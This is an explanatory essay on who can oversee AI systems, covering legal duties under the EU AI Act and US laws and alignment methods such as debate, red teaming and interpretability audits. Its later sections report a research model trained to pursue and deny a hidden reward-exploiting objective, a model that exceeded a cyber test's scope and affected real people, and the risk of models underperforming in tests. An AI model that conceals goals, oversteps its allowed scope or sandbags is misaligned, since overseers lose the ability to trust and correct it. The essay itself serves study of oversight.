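# AI oversight that relies on expert reviewers most deployers do not have

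## Who oversees AI, and who the typical deployer is

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. For example, a doctor might check a computer's reading of a scan, or an engineer might switch off a faulty chatbot. Lawmakers, AI companies and safety researchers all rely on this oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers for the systems it classes as high-risk. Such rules and proposals usually describe the job, but the organisations that use AI may not employ anyone who can do it.

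Suppose a large hospital group buys a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists check the tool's findings against the images, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for a slow loss of accuracy, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. (These roles come from a worked example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026).) Now suppose a small independent hospital buys the same tool. At night, an emergency doctor sees whether the tool has flagged a scan and acts. Nobody audits the decision, and there is no committee. If a new scanner causes the tool to miss small bleeds in older patients, the hospital group has several chances to notice, but the doctor on shift at the small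 hospital handles too few cases to see a pattern.

### The people and their jobs

The company that sells the tool is its provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. Both hospitals are deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. Most deployers bought the system they use, but an organisation that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

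Three expert roles recur in plans for overseeing AI. The first is the reviewer, who checks AI outputs or actions and can reject or correct them. In the hospital, the reviewer opens a scan, compares it with the tool's finding, and signs or changes the report, dozens of times a day and usually on top of other duties.

A red team looks for ways a system fails or can do damage in the wrong hands, usually before release. Its members write hostile or unusual inputs, record which ones produce bad results, and pass those to the developers. Most of this work happens at the provider or at a firm it hires, so a hospital that deploys the system may never meet the red team.

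An incident responder detects, contains and repairs failures. In the head-scan example, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the digital team and reports the fault to the vendor. Somebody then has to find the patients whose scans the tool misread. On most days there is no incident to handle, so the post is hard to justify in a small organisation.

Each role requires both domain expertise and knowledge of AI. Domain expertise is knowledge of the work, such as what a small bleed looks like on a scan. Knowledge of AI covers how these systems behave and fail, including that a tool can be accurate on one hospital's patients and perform poorly on another's. A radiologist may lack knowledge of AI, and a data scientist may lack domain expertise.

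Expertise is worth little without the time and authority to act. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the separate things an overseer needs to intervene, and time among the conditions the organisation has to supply. In one British case, expertise was available but changed nothing. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades based on schools' past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy authority, reports that Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review but was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements.

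People who have the authority to override an AI system also do not always use it. The EDPS describes a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham adopted in 2017. Officers kept the final say over custody but frequently followed the score. The EDPS suggests that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

### Three layers of oversight

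In a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs while they can still be changed, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight deals with many outputs over days or weeks. For example, a system designer might track the tool for drift, a gradual change in its performance, and eventually retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports.

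The layers of oversight can need different people because each depends on different information. A radiologist who sees one false alarm cannot tell whether it was chance or a fault in the tool, and unequal treatment of two groups of patients shows up only in aggregate. The systemic overseer therefore needs statistics and access to records. To retrain the model, that person also needs access to it, which a hospital that bought the tool will often lack. In such cases the provider has to do part of the systemic oversight. The compliance officer needs to know the law and the contract, and to have enough authority to give an order that costs money.

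Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist may use the tool, override it and report a suspicious pattern to the next layer. A single doctor at the small hospital could in principle fill every role, but would need the knowledge and the hours for three jobs and would be auditing their own decisions.

The roles described earlier fit this scheme only loosely. Reviewers work in the real-time layer. Incident responders start in that layer by stopping the tool, then move to the systemic layer to repair it. Red teams do most of their work before any of the layers exist.

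The framework is a way of organising the problem, and the evidence for it consists of worked examples. Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. Identifying that risk on paper is useful, but it does not establish that layered oversight reduces harm.

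### Measuring a reviewer

Monitoring an AI system is what psychologists call a signal detection task, in which the reviewer looks for signs of trouble among many normal cases. Two rates measure how well a reviewer does this. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic holds generally.

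| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs let through | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive expert | 80% | 4% | 40 | 10 | 38 | 1.1% |
| The same expert, trusting the tool | 30% | 2% | 15 | 35 | 19 | 3.6% |
| Someone who cannot judge and rejects one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 5 | 45 | 95 | 5.0% |
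| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |

The random reviewer rejects 100 outputs, more than anyone else, and so looks the most diligent. Yet 5% of the outputs this reviewer approves are wrong, the same share as with no review. A manager therefore learns almost nothing about a reviewer's accuracy by counting rejections. To calculate either rate, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong, which takes the same expertise that may be missing.

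The second row shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It affects qualified people too, so having a qualified reviewer does not guarantee that most errors are caught. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggested scores from an AI system. When the suggested score was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, whatever their level of experience.

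### The typical deployer

In the United States, 24.6% of businesses with employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in some business function in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The share was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied's running table of the Bureau's results, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, following an executive order. The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%.

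AI use rises with firm size, though less steeply than one might guess. The table shows adoption rates alongside the distribution of firms and jobs. The adoption rates are averaged over six surveys and come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, in which the software developer Willison (2026) charted the Bureau's data. The distribution comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026).

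| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US jobs | Firms using AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21.1–23.8%, depending on size |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough estimate that, of every 100 American firms using AI, about 93 have fewer than 50 employees and fewer than two have 250 or more. Allen adds that some 57% of all US firms have fewer than five employees. At the 23.3% adoption rate that Willison shows for that group, these tiny firms make up more than half of the firms using AI. Adoption in this group is also rising. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) still put it below 20%.

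In Europe the gap between large and small firms is wider. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. In Ireland that year, the CSO, the national statistics office, found AI in 57.7% of large enterprises, 28.6% of medium ones and 17.2% of small ones. Latvia's figures for 2026 are 62.9%, 28.8% and 15.3%, according to the Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that small and medium-sized firms lagged in every country it examined. Eurostat's headline figure covers only businesses with at least ten employees, so it leaves out the tiny firms that dominate the American count. *AI on the rise among European businesses* (Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 2025) mentions this limit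 in reporting the previous year's data.

Eurostat's *Use of EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026) lists a lack of relevant expertise among the difficulties that small and medium-sized firms face with AI. This refers to getting AI to work, and checking it is unlikely to be easier.

Most of these firms use AI for more ordinary work than reading brain scans. Among American firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, the most common function, and 57% use it in three functions or fewer, according to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Catching a clumsy sentence in an advertisement does not require a specialist. Still, only 2% of small, medium and mid-sized European companies said in a Eurobarometer survey that they fully automate decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions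 falters* (2026). So at nearly all of them a person nominally checks what the AI produces, but the survey answer doesn't show whether that person can tell a bad output from a good one.

Counting workers instead of organisations reverses the result. Applying the same adoption rates to jobs puts about two-thirds of the Americans who work at AI-using firms in firms with 250 or more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* makes the comparison within a single survey, in which 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its employment. Allen's note gives a wider spread for late 2025: 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI on the job, and 78% of the labour force was at firms that had adopted AI. Those numbers come from three surveys with different questions and respondents, so only part of the spread comes from counting workers instead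 of firms.

Staff used AI for work tasks in 23% of American firms, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Some of those firms had not adopted AI themselves. These companies are deployers in practice without having decided to be, and they are unlikely to have appointed a reviewer.

The people affected by AI are harder to count than the organisations that deploy it, because the business surveys do not cover them. Their number need not depend on the deployer's size. A table of adopters would count Ofqual, whose algorithm set grades for a national cohort of students, as one organisation, the same as a four-person shop that drafts its newsletters with a chatbot. Counting organisations shows how many would need an expert, but it is a poor guide to where the lack of one would do the most damage.

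### The expertise assumption

A plan for overseeing AI makes the expertise assumption if its protection disappears when the person in the oversight role is unqualified or missing. One can test this by imagining the radiologist replaced with someone who cannot read a scan, or the role left empty, and estimating how much of the reduction in harm would remain. In the invented example above, none of it remained in either case. Often the loss will be partial, and then its size is what matters.

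A rule that a radiologist must confirm every finding works only if the hospital has a radiologist available. A software lock that stops the tool from running on scanners the provider never tested works even if nobody at the hospital is watching. The provider needed an expert to decide where the lock should apply, but only once for all its customers, whereas the confirmation rule requires a reviewer at every deployer on every shift.

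An unqualified reviewer is harder to notice than a vacant post, which shows up on the rota. The reviewer still produces signatures, a log and a plausible number of rejections, so the deployer, its customers and perhaps its regulator can all believe that the check is working.

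## What laws and standards require of the overseer

For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that develops the system and the organisation that uses it. These systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices, and an AI system that needs outside approval under one of them usually also counts as high-risk. The head-scan tool in the earlier example would probably fall under Annex I.

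### Who must be competent under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* (wording as of 27 July 2026) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider may build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, keep automation bias in mind, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system safely.

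A provider can do all of this and still sell the system to a hospital where nobody can use it. Anyone can press a stop button, but only someone who can read scans can interpret a highlighted one. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support.

The Act does not specify how much competence is necessary, or whether it means domain expertise, knowledge of AI, or both. The draft did not specify this either, and Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found no list of qualifications or certificates in it. Laux thought a law covering every sector might not be able to be more specific until standards for effective oversight existed.

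The deployer pays for the overseer. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that the provider is responsible for the basic oversight tools. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for the rest, so it can train an employee, hire someone or bring in a contractor.

The Act provides no exception or alternative arrangement for a deployer that can find nobody suitable, so the deployer would be in breach as soon as it used the system. Article 26(8) explicitly bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's database, but Article 26 has no equivalent explicit ban on using a system that no competent person oversees.

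The fine for breaching most duties of this kind can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, but a regulator would first have to notice the breach. An organisational chart can show that somebody holds the oversight post, but not that the person is qualified. Even so, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams tend to point to one when they have to show they comply with Article 26(2).

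Article 27 requires more documentation from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these deployers must assess its impact on fundamental rights, describe their human oversight measures, and notify the authorities of the results. The article does not require them to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

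### Reporting failures

Deployers must also respond to incidents. Under Article 26(5), they must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 generally gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for widespread harm. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

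These duties begin only once the deployer notices a problem. The small hospital whose tool misses bleeds in older patients has nothing to report until someone compares the tool's findings with what later happened to those patients. If nobody on the staff can make that comparison, the hospital will file no reports, and a regulator will find it hard to tell it from a hospital where the tool works well. The Act does require deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so an outside investigator could reconstruct some of what happened.

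### The two-person check

Only one provision, Article 14(5), sets a minimum number of overseers. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in security footage against a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it.

A recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law, makes the two-person requirement easier for a small organisation to meet. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. A deployer with only one competent employee could therefore use someone from another organisation as the second person. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities need no second person where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law,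 although a false match in those fields can lead to someone losing their liberty.

Laux found no reason in the draft EU AI Act for requiring two overseers in biometrics and not elsewhere. The recital in the final Act cites the significant consequences of an incorrect match for the people concerned. A missed haemorrhage also has significant consequences, but the Act does not require a second overseer for systems that detect haemorrhages.

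### What the 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 but left Article 26(2) unchanged. The amending text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes Articles 25 and 27 but not Article 26. The consolidated version in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps the original wording of Article 26(2), with no exemption for small deployers.

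The amendment did change when the sentence applies and to which systems. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If a private hospital installs the head-scan tool in 2027 and the tool's design never changes significantly, the hospital could therefore stay outside Article 26(2) indefinitely. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society groups, argues that this rewards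 providers for releasing systems before the deadline.

The amendment moved the EU's machinery law to a part of Annex I where only a few of the AI Act's articles apply, and Article 26 is not one of them. A factory whose AI system is high-risk only because of its role in a machine will therefore have no duty under the Act to assign a competent overseer. The Commission must write relevant AI Act requirements into the machinery rules from August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe, but it is not yet clear whether these will require factories to staff oversight.

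For medical devices and the other products in the main part of Annex I, the Commission can limit the provider's design duties under Article 14 where sector law protects people at least as well. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the deployer would still have to find a competent person.

Small and medium-sized providers can use simplified technical documentation, and their quality management duties depend partly on their size. The amendment extends much of this relief to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. It also caps these firms' fines at the lower of the two possible ceilings.

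Most of this helps companies that develop AI. Small deployers get guidance, because the Commission's guidelines on the Act must now cover Article 26, with particular attention to smaller firms and local public authorities. If those guidelines explain what "necessary competence" means for, say, a recruitment firm with 12 employees, they could help that firm more than the rest of the amendment does, though it would still need a competent person to do the oversight.

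EDRi objects to using company size as a proxy for risk, since a mid-sized firm can build or deploy systems for surveillance or discriminatory treatment. EDRi is right that size is a poor guide to harm, as the Ofqual case showed. Size is a better guide to whether a firm can afford an expert, which is the problem the relief is meant to address. A small firm with a dangerous system is hard to regulate because it can do harm but may be unable to pay for an expert.

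### AI literacy before and after

Article 4 applies much more widely than Article 26, covering every provider and deployer, whatever the risk. It has applied since February 2025. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks, according to *AI literacy* from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. The table compares the original wording in the European Commission's *Article 4* with a draft from the Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) and the final wording.

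| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff |
| Council draft, February 2026 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to provide a sufficient level |
| Final, July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any specific level for any individual |

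Officially, the change was made because a strict duty did not suit everyone it covered. Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the old duty added a compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The recital refers to data but gives no figures. The argument is still plausible, because the old article covered a three-person shop with a chatbot as well as a bank. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform KI-Campus welcomed the change as pragmatic because companies must still do something for their staff.

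EDRi counts AI literacy among the safeguards that the amendment weakens or complicates. Other critics were responding to the Commission's original proposal, which would have taken the duty away from companies. The EU's data protection board and supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) recommended that any new duty on governments complement the companies' own. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the consumer organisation BEUC, called on legislators to reject that change. The final text meets much of these objections by keeping the duty on companies.

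Companies now have to achieve very little, though the old duty was also weak. It required only their best efforts, and the European Commission had already advised that they did not have to measure what employees knew. The law firm Travers Smith expected regulators to treat a lack of training as an aggravating factor in other breaches more often than to punish it by itself. Still, a regulator could have argued under the old wording that a company's staff knew too little. Now a company that ran a course probably has a good defence even if nobody learned anything.

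How much this matters depends on the deployer. Organisations with high-risk systems must still train the staff who operate them and maintain human oversight, as the think tank interface points out, and they may be liable for incidents linked to untrained staff. The recital in the Council's February draft made a similar point, citing Article 26(2) as a separate duty. The final recital omits that sentence, but the duty is unchanged.

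However, Article 26(2) does not apply to anyone until December 2027. For a company that ranks job applicants with AI today, the only general duty under the Act to make staff competent is the softened Article 4, although data protection and employment law also apply. Most deployers will stay in that position after 2027 because they use AI for work, such as marketing, that the Act does not class as high-risk. For them, critics are largely right that legislators removed the requirement's substance, though the harm may be small because the work is ordinary.

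### Standards and American state laws

In the United States, the best-known general text on managing AI risk is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and for making operators proficient. It also recommends that they decide who is responsible for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that they involve assessors who did not build the system in regular evaluations. An organisation would need several kinds of expert to follow all of these recommendations, but an organisation without any can ignore them without penalty unless a contract or a law requires it to comply.

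ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is also voluntary, but outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The organisation must determine what competence its AI work requires, make sure that the people doing the work have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of this. An auditor can therefore object to a reviewer with no record of relevant training. But the organisation decides what competence the work requires, and the certificate covers its management system, so certification does not show that any particular reviewer can tell a good output from a bad one.

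Earlier standards contained even less guidance. Laux reviewed the 20 documents ISO's AI committee had published by August 2023 and found nothing on how to make oversight effective. One technical report required high-risk systems to have "a qualified human in the loop" to authorise automated decisions, but Laux found no explanation of which competences that person needs.

American states have instead regulated the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires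 annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws require experts at the organizations most likely to have them. A developer with $500 million in revenue can employ incident responders and pay auditors. The laws do not regulate oversight at the hospital or the recruitment firm, and their reporting rules would rarely cover failures there. Critical safety incidents under SB 53 involve dangers such as stolen model weights, loss of control and catastrophic harm. A tool's failure to detect small bleeds at one hospital would not qualify, even if patients died.

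### Green's objection and Laux's reply

Green (2022) questioned the idea behind such rules before the AI Act became law, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some of the policies restricted decisions made without any human, some required that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued from the available experiments that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies then cause harm themselves, because a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line workers.

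The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result. EU data protection authorities responded that oversight must be more than a token gesture. Laux considers the AI Act an improvement because it also covers systems that only make recommendations and requires overseers to be competent. But Green's objection still applies to the Act. Under Article 14, an overseer should be able to remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of a bias does not guarantee that a person can resist it.

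Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify doing so in writing, support its proposed form of human oversight with evidence, and submit both to public review. If no evidence existed, the agency would have to run experiments on how people and the algorithm perform together. A deployer with no qualified reviewer would fail this test before using the system, whereas Article 26(2) lets it start and leaves a regulator to discover the lack of a reviewer afterward.

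Laux builds on this proposal with what he calls institutionalised distrust. Democracies hold elections and separate powers because officials can be incompetent or self-interested, and Laux would design AI oversight on the same assumption. He distinguishes overseers who can shape a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, from those who review it afterwards, such as an auditor. A hospital auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

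Laux proposes six principles. The first is justification, which includes testing whether overseers perform reliably. Laux finds no such test in the draft Act, and the final Articles 14 and 26 do not contain one either. The second is to rotate auditors, so that they do not go easy on a client in order to be hired again. The third is to have groups make decisions, for the same reason that courts use juries. One person may be biased or corrupt, but several people are less likely to share the same fault. The other three are limits on each institution's powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

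Some of these safeguards conflict when experts are scarce. Laux acknowledges that rotation can deprive auditors of the experience that makes them competent. Each group decision requires several qualified people, and testing reviewers requires experts too. Laux wrote mainly for public institutions, and a ministry might manage all this. The small hospital has one emergency doctor on at night, so nobody else is available to rotate in or give a second opinion.

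## What alignment and safety proposals require of people

The AI Act makes each deployer find its own competent overseer. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mostly assign the skilled work to the provider, before anyone buys the system. Their proposals fall into a few families, and the same five questions apply to each. The last column of the table shows the results of the test for the expertise assumption, which are judgements rather than measurements.

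| Proposal | What the person does | Skill | How often | Where | What remains without that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feedback in training | Rates answers or writes the marking scheme | Domain expertise | During each round of training | Provider | Training continues with AI ratings, but nobody catches their systematic errors |
| Scalable oversight | Judges AI work with AI help, or checks that an AI judge is reliable | Enough to follow an argument, plus domain expertise to validate the method | Throughout training, possibly also in use | Mostly provider | Unknown wherever no program can check the answers |
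| Red teaming and dangerous-capability tests | Attacks the system and interprets the results | Security, biology or another field, plus knowledge of AI | Before release and after major changes | Provider, public institute or hired firm | Software can repeat known attacks, but new ones go unfound |
| Audits using a model's internals | Searches for goals the model conceals | AI research | At least once per model | Provider, or outsiders with deep access | Automated auditors find some problems |
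| Safety cases | Writes or challenges the argument that a system is safe enough | Several specialisms | Per model or reporting period | Provider and outside reviewers | The safeguards still run, but nobody has tested the reasons for relying on them |
| Runtime monitoring | Decides what to do about flagged actions | Domain expertise and knowledge of the system | Whenever an alert arrives | Provider and each deployer | Automatic blocks still work, but other alerts have no effect |

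Only runtime monitoring needs somebody on duty wherever the AI system runs. Software monitors the system as it works and passes suspicious actions to that person.

### Feedback and scalable oversight

Developers train a language model partly by rewarding it for good answers. A computer can test code by running it, but there is no comparable test for a short story or a plan for a laboratory experiment. In these fields, developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts, other AI models, or both, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal.

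Typically, an expert compares two answers and picks the better one. The developer then trains an automatic scorer, called a reward model, to predict such choices, and uses its scores to train the language model, so a limited number of expert judgements can shape the answers to millions of questions.

Expert ratings are expensive. Developers also usually collect them in advance, so the model may be producing different kinds of answers by the time they use the ratings. AI ratings are cheaper, but they contain errors, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Elasky and colleagues note that remedies for these problems often rely on human experts to write marking schemes and select data. That takes fewer experts than marking every answer, but one bad rule in a scheme affects every answer marked against it. If the developer uses no experts at all, training will still produce a fluent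 model, and customers would have trouble telling it from one trained with expert help.

Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. In debate, one such method, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Of the families in the table, scalable oversight deals most directly with the shortage of experts, but developers still need experts, or some other source of correct answers, to test whether its methods work. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on code and logic puzzles because a program could check the solutions, and they leave open whether their results apply to fields without such a check.

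The judges in that experiment were themselves AI models. If developers adopt this arrangement, people will check whether the AI judge is reliable enough to use, instead of judging individual answers themselves. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing two things before relying on debate: whether the AI critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A developer could run these tests once for each pair of models, but a deployer without a reliable set of right and wrong answers could not run them.

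### Red teams and dangerous-capability tests

When a red team finds inputs that produce bad results, the developers retrain the model or add filters, and the team tries again. Software can repeat the old attacks on each new version to catch fixes that have stopped working. Finding a new kind of attack still usually takes someone who knows the field.

Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm a model could do without safeguards. Testers therefore switch the safeguards off and help the model perform as well as it can, because a dangerous model could look harmless if it underperformed. They also need to recognise when the model has succeeded. For example, only someone who knows laboratory work can tell a workable recipe for a pathogen from one that merely sounds technical.

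The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Security experts were needed to build the challenge, and experts were needed again to work out from the transcripts why the model had acted as it did. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access as standard, which protects people even when nobody is reading the transcripts.

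A developer can recruit more people to search for unintended or unsafe AI behaviour than it could employ. In August and September 2025, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered rewards to anyone who could show an AI system pursuing an unintended or unsafe goal. They received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. The organisers still had to write the criteria and choose the winners. An organisation without experts could run such a competition and then be unable to judge the submissions.

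### The search for a hidden objective

A model might behave well in every test and still have a goal its developer did not intend. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues built a model with such a goal and tested whether auditors could discover it.

Researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases supposedly found in reward models. According to one document, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases and left the rest out of this training. The finished model exploited those as well. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

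Four teams of researchers then had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause, without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find it.

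The successful teams used several methods between them. One was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. If a feature for reward-model bias becomes active during a request for a cake recipe, an auditor can search the training data for documents on that subject. Other methods involved only conversation. In a follow-up study, the researchers got the model to reveal its objective by having it write the user's side of the dialogue. This worked because they had trained it to keep the objective secret only when it spoke as the assistant.

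This took a good deal of skill, because someone had to know what a sparse autoencoder can and cannot reveal, suspect a link between chocolate and reward models, and rule out more innocent explanations. The exercise does not show how much of the success came from skill and how much from access, because every team consisted of researchers and only one had restricted access. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. With only one such team, luck may also have played a part.

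A real hidden objective would probably be harder to find. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. There would be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident in training.

Almost every deployer has the same restricted access as the fourth team and much less skill. Even if the small hospital hired one of the researchers, it could not carry out this kind of audit unless the provider also handed over the weights and the data.

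### How far automated auditing replaces the auditors

Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input. The agent could talk to the model and use tools for inspecting its internal features. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, they report that a single investigation uncovered the hidden objective 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

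Agents can easily repeat an investigation, so even a low success rate is useful. But the researchers could calculate these rates only because they knew the answer. In a real audit, the developer would receive many reports, some describing real problems and others false leads, and would need someone who could tell them apart.

Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025, requires less of its user. The user describes a scenario in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the users and software tools in that scenario as it interacts with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour. The user doesn't need the weights or much programming skill, so an enthusiastic employee could try it on a deployer's customer-service chatbot. The employee would still have to think of the right scenarios and decide whether a high-scoring transcript showed a problem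 that mattered to the business.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools more systematically in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours that the models do not disclose when asked. Their investigating agent did best with tools that only converse with the model. This is encouraging for organisations that cannot inspect the internals of the systems they buy, though they would still have to interpret the agent's findings. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not help the agent, so a developer cannot judge an automated auditor by testing its parts separately.

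Activation oracles are models that answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. They could spare auditors much of the specialised work of reading features. However, in a 2026 test by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, described in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), the oracles performed significantly worse without a safe base model to start from. The test was a worst case, in which the models fully expressed their planted quirks. The researchers did not settle whether an oracle built from an early version of a model could audit a later one. Even if it could, usually only the developer has the early version.

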